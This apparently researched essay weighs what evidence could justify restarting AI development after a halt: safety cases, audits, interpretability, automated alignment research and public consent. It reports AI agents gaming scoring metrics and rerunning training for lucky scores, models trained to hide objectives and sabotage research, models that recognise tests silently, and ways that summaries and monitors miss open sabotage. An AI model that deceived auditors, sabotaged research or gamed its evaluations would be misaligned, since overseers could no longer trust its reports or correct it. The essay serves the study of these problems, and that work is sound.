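Random tests seldom find rare failures, so testers also search for them deliberately, and finding one can be enough to refute a claim of safety. Testers may pressure a model over a long conversation, write the opening words of its answer, or build scenarios in which it would benefit from misbehaving.

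An adversarial search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The testers do not sample from ordinary use, so the 3/n rule does not apply, and the result depends on their skill. In the trial Finke describes, members of the public quickly broke defences that had held against the original testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the result of such a search, which found no evidence of a critical-severity "jailbreak", a trick that defeats a model's safeguards.

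Jailbreak tests show whether a user can make a model do something harmful, whereas a restart depends on what the model would do on its own. Testers can imitate but not reproduce some situations that might lead it to do harm, such as having real control over its successor's training.

### Deliberately flawed models

Researchers can test how well a search finds flaws by planting one in a model and seeing whether auditors who do not know about it can find it. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposed this as a check on auditors' ability to predict how AI systems behave.

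Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the largest collection of results here in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

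The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the flawed model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs when they had used documents describing the behaviour. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when they had used examples of the behaviour itself, together with the stronger training against confession.

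The same experiments show that what an adversarial search finds depends on what the searchers are looking for. Petri, an automated tester that stages long conversations to provoke misbehaviour, came with scenarios mostly about high-stakes sabotage. When given summaries of Petri's conversations, the investigator did slightly worse overall than with conversation alone (30.9%). The investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a behaviour involving animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

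Auditors can use these detection rates to calculate how much a clean audit should reassure them. Suppose they start by estimating a 10% chance that a system hides a serious flaw. If their audit catches 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that estimate only to about 4.5%. Real audits do raise false alarms; in *RSI Control* (2026), for example, an AI auditor examining newly trained successor models identified the planted objective in a third of runs, with a false-positive rate of 36%.

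People can improve on these results, at least in easy cases. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 scenarios, and a human auditor had two hours to study them. The auditor classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur.

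Petri's summaries and scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained open statements of intent to sabotage, but the software lost these when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a report. This is worrying for AI-driven research, where the volume of evidence would push companies towards reading summaries. The successful part of the experiment was also a modest test, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. MATS, a research training programme, reports that three of four teams found a model's concealed objective in an earlier audit.

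People devised all of these flaws and planted them with brief extra training. A hidden aim that emerged during a model's main training might be easier or harder to find. The AuditBench results suggest caution, since detection rates varied greatly even between two ways of planting the same behaviour.

### Interpretability

Auditors could avoid relying on a model's behaviour if they could read its internal workings. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent.

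*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

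As a check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet. The description of its activations indicated that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the description to point to "mouse" instead, converted it back into an activation and inserted the resulting change into the model. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the descriptions capture, though imperfectly, something the model uses.

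This method can also measure evaluation awareness. The researchers applied it to 16 tests of Opus 4.6. On ten of them, the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The rate in real coding sessions was 4%. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged in all 11 cases tried. Testers could use such measurements to discard unconvincing tests, which would make the remaining behavioural evidence more valuable.

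But the descriptions also often contain false statements. Researchers can check statements about the text a model is reading against the text itself, but they have no similar check for statements about what the model believes or intends, which a safety case would need. On the blackmail test, the method also detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response.

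Interpretability tools have not yet outperformed good questioning in general. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered a model's internals raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and made almost no difference on a harder group. One tool, which pushed models' internal activity towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results from training models to describe behaviours they have learned. With this method, an investigator succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best tool that reads model internals.

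About two in five flaws still go undiscovered, and the method relies on a model's reports about itself. According to Google DeepMind's paper, an interpretability result can carry much weight in a safety case only if confidence in it is high. None of these detection rates is nearly high enough to provide that confidence.

### Mathematical guarantees

A proof could cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do, so it might rule out a harmful output entirely. Finke describes a research plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for producing such a proof. Researchers would use interpretability to extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned. They would then state the safety requirements in formal language and attach a proof, which a computer can check, that the extracted algorithms meet them.

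The plan needs an exact account of what the network computes, but current interpretability provides descriptions that are partial and sometimes false. It also needs a formal requirement to check the network against. Writing one seems feasible for a rule such as "no program in this data centre may open an outside connection", but nobody has a comparable definition of a hidden aim. Even a valid proof would give false comfort if it were about the wrong property.

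*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites theorems showing when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its goals. These theorems apply to idealised agents, and it is still an open question how such requirements would hold up over long series of revisions in systems built on language models.

Debate training has a mathematical basis too. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get correct answers to a very large class of problems, including many that the judge could not solve alone. Buhl and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this works for debaters with realistic limits. A dishonest debater might offer an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. A model might also avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. Their safety case needs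 evidence that this second problem is not occurring, and in 2025 they did not know how to obtain it.

### Combining imperfect evidence

Since no single kind of evidence is good enough, Buhl and colleagues hope to combine several. If the arguments are independent, a decent safety case may be possible even though each has weaknesses. For example, five independent methods that each miss 40% of flaws would together miss only about 1%. But if all five miss the same flaws, they would together still miss 40%.

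Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated safety research is likely to have shared blind spots. AI researchers built from the same model share its training and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Developers also train them to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that people overlook. Human reviewers may not think to look for some mistakes, such as an AI researcher naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

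Even if every AI system involved is honest, a safety case could convince everyone, including the AI researchers who helped to write it, and still be wrong. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but here the error might be discovered only after a misaligned system was in use.

There is also no agreed way to decide from the evidence whether restarting is safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Meinke et al., 2024) found no scientific consensus on what evidence would support the assumptions behind its arguments. Companies currently express their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. A regulator with a numerical limit, such as the 1% per month that the AI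 Futures Project suggests, could not tell from "low" whether a company was within the limit.

### Westover's case against safety cases

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project on November 30, 2026, Westover (2026) argues against making safety cases the main control on AI development. In the system Westover considers, before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must stop development until it has addressed their concerns.

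Westover's central objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing serious damage is safe. Auditors would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" about confusing and disputed evidence while companies pressed hard to continue. Westover expects that dangerous models would get through, now with official approval. Vague standards would also leave room for favouritism between companies, and could lead auditors to hold up a safe system for so long that a rival country gets ahead.

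Another objection is that checking deployments is too narrow and may come too late, because thieves could steal a company's research before it deploys anything. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is shouldn't rely on the brakes working perfectly. A promise to stop later is also less credible to other companies and governments than stopping now.

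Westover writes about development that is still under way, so the objections don't all apply equally to a restart. The comparison with the cliff is much weaker once everyone has stopped. Theft remains a danger that a safety case for one model would not address. The lack of a method for making a compelling case matters as much at a restart as before a halt, and commercial pressure could be greater, because companies would have idle chips and months or years of lost revenue to recover.

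Any sensible way of ending a halt requires some assessment of risk, because a fixed date would end it whether or not the danger had passed. Westover accepts that risk assessment is important for setting the pace of AI progress, but objects to relying on today's methods and to looking only at the immediate risks of deployment. Westover's plan starts with simple limits, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. Westover would then seek an international ban lasting until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Someone would have to decide when that science had arrived and whether a particular system met its standards, and the result would look much like a safety case. Westover's argument is therefore a reason not to accept safety cases now, but not a reason to do without them when a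 halt ends.

Existing methods could also make part of the judgement less arbitrary. An exit condition could require auditors to be tested on models they have never seen, some deliberately flawed and some sound, to measure how many flaws they catch and how many sound models they wrongly flag. Nobody could then present an audit that misses two flaws in five as strong evidence of safety. The test would not show how well auditors detect flaws nobody has thought of, and setting the pass mark would still take judgement, but people could debate it using published numbers.

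Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, offers another partial answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra agrees that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Because companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more concrete evidence. Scientists with no stake in a company's revenue could then check the reasoning, and everyone could see which evaluators were too lenient. That would make it harder to approve a weak case under commercial pressure. But it would work only as far as companies allowed publication, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's study of research speed suggest that they might not allow much.

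There is disagreement about how long it would take to make a convincing case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends on things developers can influence, including how carefully they train a model and how well they can look inside it. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely and opposes a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. If Lifland is right, the five-year treaty that Finke recommends could expire before anyone could write the safety case.

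## Whether that evidence can be produced during a halt

If a halt can end only when researchers know how to build the next AI systems safely, alignment research has to advance while capabilities stand still. People disagree about whether it can.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, names three abilities on which safe development depends. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

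A halt only gives researchers time. They have to use it to learn both how to build safe systems and how to evaluate whether a system is safe. If they could build safe systems but not evaluate them, no honest judge could approve a restart. Better evaluation without progress on safety would only keep confirming that the next system is dangerous.

### The case that research can advance

At the current pace, a team that spends a year studying a model may finish after several newer ones have replaced it. A halt would keep the same models available for as long as the work takes.

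*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 post, records a conversation with antra, an alignment researcher at Anima Labs. The post's author favoured a pause before the conversation and was warier of one afterwards. A commenter replies that researchers could still test their ideas during a pause by running experiments below a fixed ceiling on capability. They would develop a technique on one model, then try it on more capable models up to the ceiling, with no pressure to release the next product. This would make part of the alignment problem checkable, since researchers could predict how a technique will work on a stronger existing model and then test the prediction.

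Carlsmith expects the first few years of a halt to be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. By Carlsmith's rough estimate, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The range reflects two harms that safe superintelligence might prevent, other existential catastrophes (perhaps 0.1% per year) and ordinary deaths (about 0.75% of people per year). Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily reduce risk this quickly for years, though maybe not for decades, and warns against requiring something like a formal proof before a restart. But nobody has measured how fast alignment research reduces risk, so a judge could not yet apply this test.

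A halt would also free up labour. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose moving talent and computing power from the riskiest automated AI research into safety work and spreading the benefits of existing AI. At the self-improvement threshold, much of that talent would be AI systems.

### Experiments with AI alignment researchers

Two Anthropic experiments give some idea of what this labour could achieve. In the first, the April experiment on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, AI agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23%. Fist and Khan describe these figures as performance improvements rather than shares of that gap.

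In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the weak supervisor, standing in for people, and a 4-billion-parameter model as the strong model, standing in for an AI more capable than people. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was the share of the accuracy gap closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. If those two accuracies were 60% and 80%, a score of 23% would mean 64.6% accuracy, and a score of 97% would mean 79.4%.

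The two humans, who also wrote the paper, spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and could invent their own methods. The copies worked 800 hours in total, while two people could work at most 336 hours in a week, even without sleep. The copies could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test questions partly served as practice.

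Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the agents' best method reached 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, which it had not been designed for. The second-best reached 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that a fault in their setup caused this failure. The summary calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but the paper gives it a score of 78% and reports no production-scale trial of the method that scored 97%.

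The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent ignored the weak model and had the strong one pick the most common answer to each problem. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Anthropic stresses that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success.

The later experiment was broader, covering ten known alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed ways of training a small open model, and each proposal got about half an hour on one chip. They could see their scores on several public benchmarks but not on another, hidden one. For all ten failures, the leading method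 improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

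In the part of the study closest to what a halt would need, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, and it was only slightly less capable than the model it was training (156 against 158 on a common index).

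A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, mostly for rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is worrying for a plan that relies on large teams.

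### Work that is hard to check

AI agents can evidently improve a metric quickly once people have chosen it. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that this helps capability research much more than alignment research. Capabilities have clear measures that a weak model cannot fake. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to define and score, and a model that recognises a test can appear to have them. Alignment researchers also face conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to be aligned, or what it should do when people with authority over it disagree.

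Lermen's asymmetry is a stronger argument for halting than against doing research during a halt. Slow alignment research falls further behind capabilities in a race, but if capabilities stand still, even slow progress accumulates. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs to study them, and a halt would give them time to do this.

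But it would not make the results easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Alignment involves many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a result on an honesty test implies about a much more powerful system. The way to expose a mistaken judgement is to build and deploy the stronger system, which a halt forbids.

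AI agents doing the research would also produce far more text than people could read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, while 1,000 people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day. At that rate, those people would need 27 years to read one day's output. Running fewer agents would reduce the amount to read, but would give up some of the benefit of AI labour. Other AI systems could summarise the work, but Lermen points out that a trustworthy AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is trying to produce.

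In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith suggests automating alignment research in stages, starting with work that people can check through experiments or formal methods and using the results to help automate the conceptual part. An earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, proposes that AI researchers doing experimental work test and improve the methods people use to evaluate research. Anthropic similarly hopes, for its first experiment, that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones might help train AI systems to judge fuzzier work. The experiments so far support only the first stage.

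### Whether results carry over to stronger models

Even research that people can check may not apply to the systems built after a restart. The commenter who defends research below a ceiling considers the deciding question to be whether alignment work on one model transfers to the next. If it doesn't, the commenter expects disaster with or without a pause. The commenter does not know whether two to five years of experiments on GPT-4o alone, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would have yielded techniques that prevented the Hugging Face breach.

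During a halt, researchers could test whether safety techniques carry over to stronger models. They would develop the techniques using only older models, commit to them, and then apply them to the strongest model the halt allows. This test would be easier than the real problem, because the researchers would already know how later models had misbehaved. Success would still be useful evidence, and repeated failure would be a strong reason not to restart.

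So far the evidence on transfer is mixed. The methods in the ten-failure study kept working on somewhat larger models, while the method Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 did not. These steps between models are all small compared with the step from current systems to superintelligence.

The models researchers have may also lack some dangerous properties. Chen and colleagues warn that certain failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Another commenter on the August post worries that future systems that keep learning while in use, which most current models do not, might not stay aligned even if they started out that way. The commenter compares them to a body whose safeguards against cancer slowly fail. If the halt came before such systems existed, researchers would have to study the problem through imitations.

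### Incentives once progress stops

In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra calls doing the science during a pause "a pipe dream". Antra argues that the rewards for breaking a pause would be enormous, since AI is useful even to people who develop it in secret, and that political committees would make slower and worse decisions than companies under market pressure. Antra also warns that AI systems might come to see people as adversaries, which could rule out alignment methods that depend on cooperation. Antra doubts that more funding would solve alignment, having seen well-funded disciplines decline because they relied on misleading laboratory results.

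The commenter who supports research under a ceiling agrees that committees would do badly, but still prefers them to a market because they would at least be aiming for alignment rather than sales. The opposing side asks who would decide which findings to adopt, how those findings would change the treaty's limits, and who would fund further work. The commenter explains only how to test a technique, so these questions remain open.

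Whether companies produce this evidence would depend largely on the rule for ending the halt. A company with no prospect of a restart has little commercial reason to study how to align models it may never build. If alignment results could end the halt, the same company would have a very strong reason to produce them, but it would gain from evidence of safety and lose from discovering a new danger. People who would not profit from a restart would therefore need to fund at least some of the research.

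The research might also have to finish quickly. By antra's estimate, regulators could prevent new training for at most three or four years before somebody broke the rules. Carlsmith is also confident only of a few years, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power developers need. One estimate is that this requirement halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half, though progress would probably slow during a pause. Carlsmith considers a few years well worth having, while antra thinks an attempt likely to fail would leave people worse off. Three or four years is well short of the time Lifland expects the work to take.

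### Where to stop

The best time to halt depends on what researchers need from the models available during the halt. Models from an earlier halt would be less able to escape, deceive their overseers or sabotage safety research. Carlsmith adds that the world may also be safer at that earlier point because more capable AI could make biological weapons easier to create.

If a halt comes later, the models available during it are closer to the ones a restart would produce, so their failures are more informative. These models are also better at research. Wen and colleagues found that some approaches mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones.

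Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* describes a possible "sweet spot" in which AI is powerful enough to help substantially with safety but not yet able to disempower humanity. Efforts to restrain AI development could aim for this spot, but Carlsmith doubts that people could benefit from it for long.

Halting at the self-improvement threshold relies on models there being capable enough to help produce the evidence but not too dangerous to use. This is risky because the same skills make a model useful and dangerous. An AI system that can do most AI research could also sabotage it, or work on a successor without permission. Developers also learn what a model can do only after training it, so they could easily overshoot if they planned to stop just short of danger. Stopping early and relaxing the limit in small steps would reduce that risk, but each step would need its own evidence.

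### What a halt would have to permit

The strictest proposals would stop almost all AI development and leave the question of safety research for later. Some supporters do not want anyone to attempt alignment yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, would use the time to enhance human intelligence and let the enhanced humans solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, because researchers would first have to develop the biology and would then still depend on a small number of slow human brains. A halt that might last only a few years would therefore have to permit alignment research on AI systems.

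Carlsmith writes that, for automated research, the rules would have to allow enough computing power to run the AI researchers and access to sufficiently capable models. The Anthropic experiments also required training. The AI Futures Project's simplest halt, which reserves all the companies' computing power for customers, would have ruled out both experiments inside an AI company. Researchers would need permission for many small training runs and for some retraining of large existing models. They would also need companies to preserve partly trained versions of those models, like the one Sonnet 5 worked on, and share them with outside scientists.

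Some of this work would make AI more capable. The first Anthropic experiment, for example, measured success by how well a model performed a task without being trained on correct answers. A method that works might help people supervise superhuman systems, but might also help a developer train a stronger model. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns that small capability gains from safety work add up, especially if every researcher dismisses their own contribution as minor. During a halt, published gains could help anyone breaking the rules and would add to the overhang.

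Regulators could require researchers to measure capabilities before and after each experiment. Chen and colleagues did this, but rejected a method only if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. During a halt, regulators would need to detect improvements too, and across a much wider range of skills. They could also keep the most sensitive methods secret, but would then lose the outside scrutiny that makes safety evidence credible. Another option is to tighten limits on computing power as algorithms improve. Allowing only small experiments would be the easiest rule to enforce, but the failed trial on Sonnet 4 suggests that results from small models would be a poor basis for restarting work on large ones.

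## Security, scientific agreement and public consent as further conditions

A restart could go badly even if researchers knew how to align the new systems. Someone could steal a model, users could use it to cause harm, or it could put people out of work faster than governments can respond. Some proposed conditions for ending the pause therefore concern the world around the AI system.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

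The best-known conditions of this kind come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025. It would bar anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses a lower threshold of "most cognitive tasks".

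The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who agree on little else in politics. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures. The Statement leaves both conditions undefined, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign.

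Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition, but the second would let the public refuse a system that scientists consider safe.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised several objections in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate. A law would have to define superintelligence, and Ball expects any definition to include useful, harmless systems, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics. He also argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so the law would have to exempt some approved group, which would gain a dangerous monopoly.

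Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require companies to show independent experts that the harms from a powerful system are acceptably small. This avoids having to define superintelligence, but as Ball pointed out, it turns the prohibition into a licensing system. It also leaves out the public's consent and doesn't settle how companies would get the evidence without building the system.

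Ball objects more to the exit condition than to the prohibition. In an exchange reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by Mowshowitz, Ball wrote that a call never to build superintelligence would have drawn no protest. The phrase "until proven safe" caused concern because Ball could not see how the necessary research would proceed. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who had assumed the clause was a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doubts that Ball would have stayed silent.

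A reader of the same post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably none did before people started using it. But few inventors have believed that their own product might cause human extinction, so a stricter test for superintelligence is easy to defend, though it is harder to write one that people can apply.

### Measuring scientific consensus

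The Statement's condition is scientific agreement that development "will be done" safely. To agree on that, scientists would have to predict how carefully companies and governments will behave, and computer scientists have no special expertise in this. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a narrower condition, which Finke quotes as an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Researchers are better able to judge whether a method works, but a working method doesn't help if a company applies it carelessly.

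The answer would also depend on who counts as an expert. In Bryson Gillette Insights' survey of 2,000 US adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. An even larger share of them supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. Respondents who scored highest on a quiz about current AI capabilities tended to want stronger regulation than others did. These respondents were members of the public, not leading scientists, but their answers suggest that a panel of experts chosen by occupation could have different leanings from one chosen by knowledge.

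Tegmark would exclude anyone who works for the companies. This avoids a conflict of interest but also excludes many of the people who know the most advanced models best. The remaining experts could form a sound opinion only if the companies gave them access to the models and the evidence.

The required share matters just as much. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The other 62% presumably gave a lower figure. If "consensus" meant that a majority of researchers put the risk below 10%, the field would already have reached it in 2023, but it would have been far from a threshold of nine in ten. The survey asked about AI in general, whereas a judge would need opinions on a particular system or method.

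Opinion may be just as divided now. Finke proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about what the risks are and which methods best address them, and expects contradictory answers with "no clear majority". Amodei and Lifland, who both follow the field closely, disagree by years about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Finke expects views to converge as the risks become more apparent. A halt could slow this convergence because there would be fewer new systems to reveal the risks.

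Negotiators could avoid some of these disputes by choosing the panel, the question and the required level of agreement before the halt begins, when nobody knows which side those choices will favour. They might require, for example, that 80% of a named panel put the chance of catastrophe from a proposed system below one in a thousand. Slightly more than a fifth of the panel could then block a restart. That may be appropriate when the minority fears extinction, but it gives both sides a strong reason to fight over who sits on the panel.

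### What the polls ask

Several polls have asked Americans about conditions like those in the Statement. Bryson Gillette Insights ran one for the Future of Life Institute in September and October 2025, in which respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact question wording and results from a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national survey of adults published in September 2026.

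| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette Insights, 2025 | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% "never" or only once it is proven safe and controllable; "never" alone, 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails? | Ban 21%, guardrails 66% |
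| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | Agree 82%, disagree 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four options on the pace of development is closest to your view? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points, from 63%, when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can show that they can control it. That question included no alternative and no drawbacks. A politician could therefore cite the survey for or against a halt.

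Advocates have also overstated the 2025 results. Tegmark said at the Statement's launch that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% includes people who were unsure and roughly 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

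For an exit condition, the most important figure may be the 30% who answered "never". About 34% would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe, 16% already accepted its development under current conditions, and 16% had mixed views. If proof of safety satisfied everyone except those who said "never" or were unsure, support would reach about 66%. That would fall just short of a two-thirds requirement unless some opponents changed their minds.

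More recent polls show continued unease. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in another survey that month opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes Americans as wanting to slow development without stopping it. People gave these answers while companies were racing one another, and might answer differently after several years of a halt, if asked whether to accept a particular system that scientists had declared safe.

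### A poll, a parliament or a referendum

A government could test consent with a poll, and could repeat it cheaply with the same wording. But respondents often answer without much thought and have no responsibility for the outcome, and whoever writes the question has great influence over the result.

Parliament would debate a specific text before voting, members could attach safeguards to their approval, and voters could later punish members who chose badly. However, companies can lobby a few hundred legislators more easily than a whole electorate, and a majority in parliament may approve something most voters oppose.

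A referendum is the most direct way for the public to give consent, but it takes months to organise, allows only a yes or a no, and gives companies that would profit from a restart a reason to fund expensive campaigns. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so it would need either to create one or to use another test of public consent.

An international halt also raises the question of whose consent counts. China holds no competitive national elections, and Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI are sparse in most countries. People in countries without AI companies would share the risk of extinction but might have no vote on the decision.

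For a democracy, a vote in parliament seems the most practical formal test of public consent, and polls that use the same wording each time could check whether members are ignoring the public. Consent to a restart would not settle who should supervise it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

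### Security against theft

A safety case covers a model as its developer runs it, with monitoring and limits on its use. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run a copy without these protections. They can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall it.

Research secrets may be even harder to protect, since a thief might need only a short description of a new training method. Westover warns that stolen algorithms could do harm even if the company that discovered them never built a dangerous model. At the self-improvement threshold, those secrets would include how to make AI systems do AI research, so a thief with enough chips could use them to continue self-improvement without following the rules that apply to everyone else.

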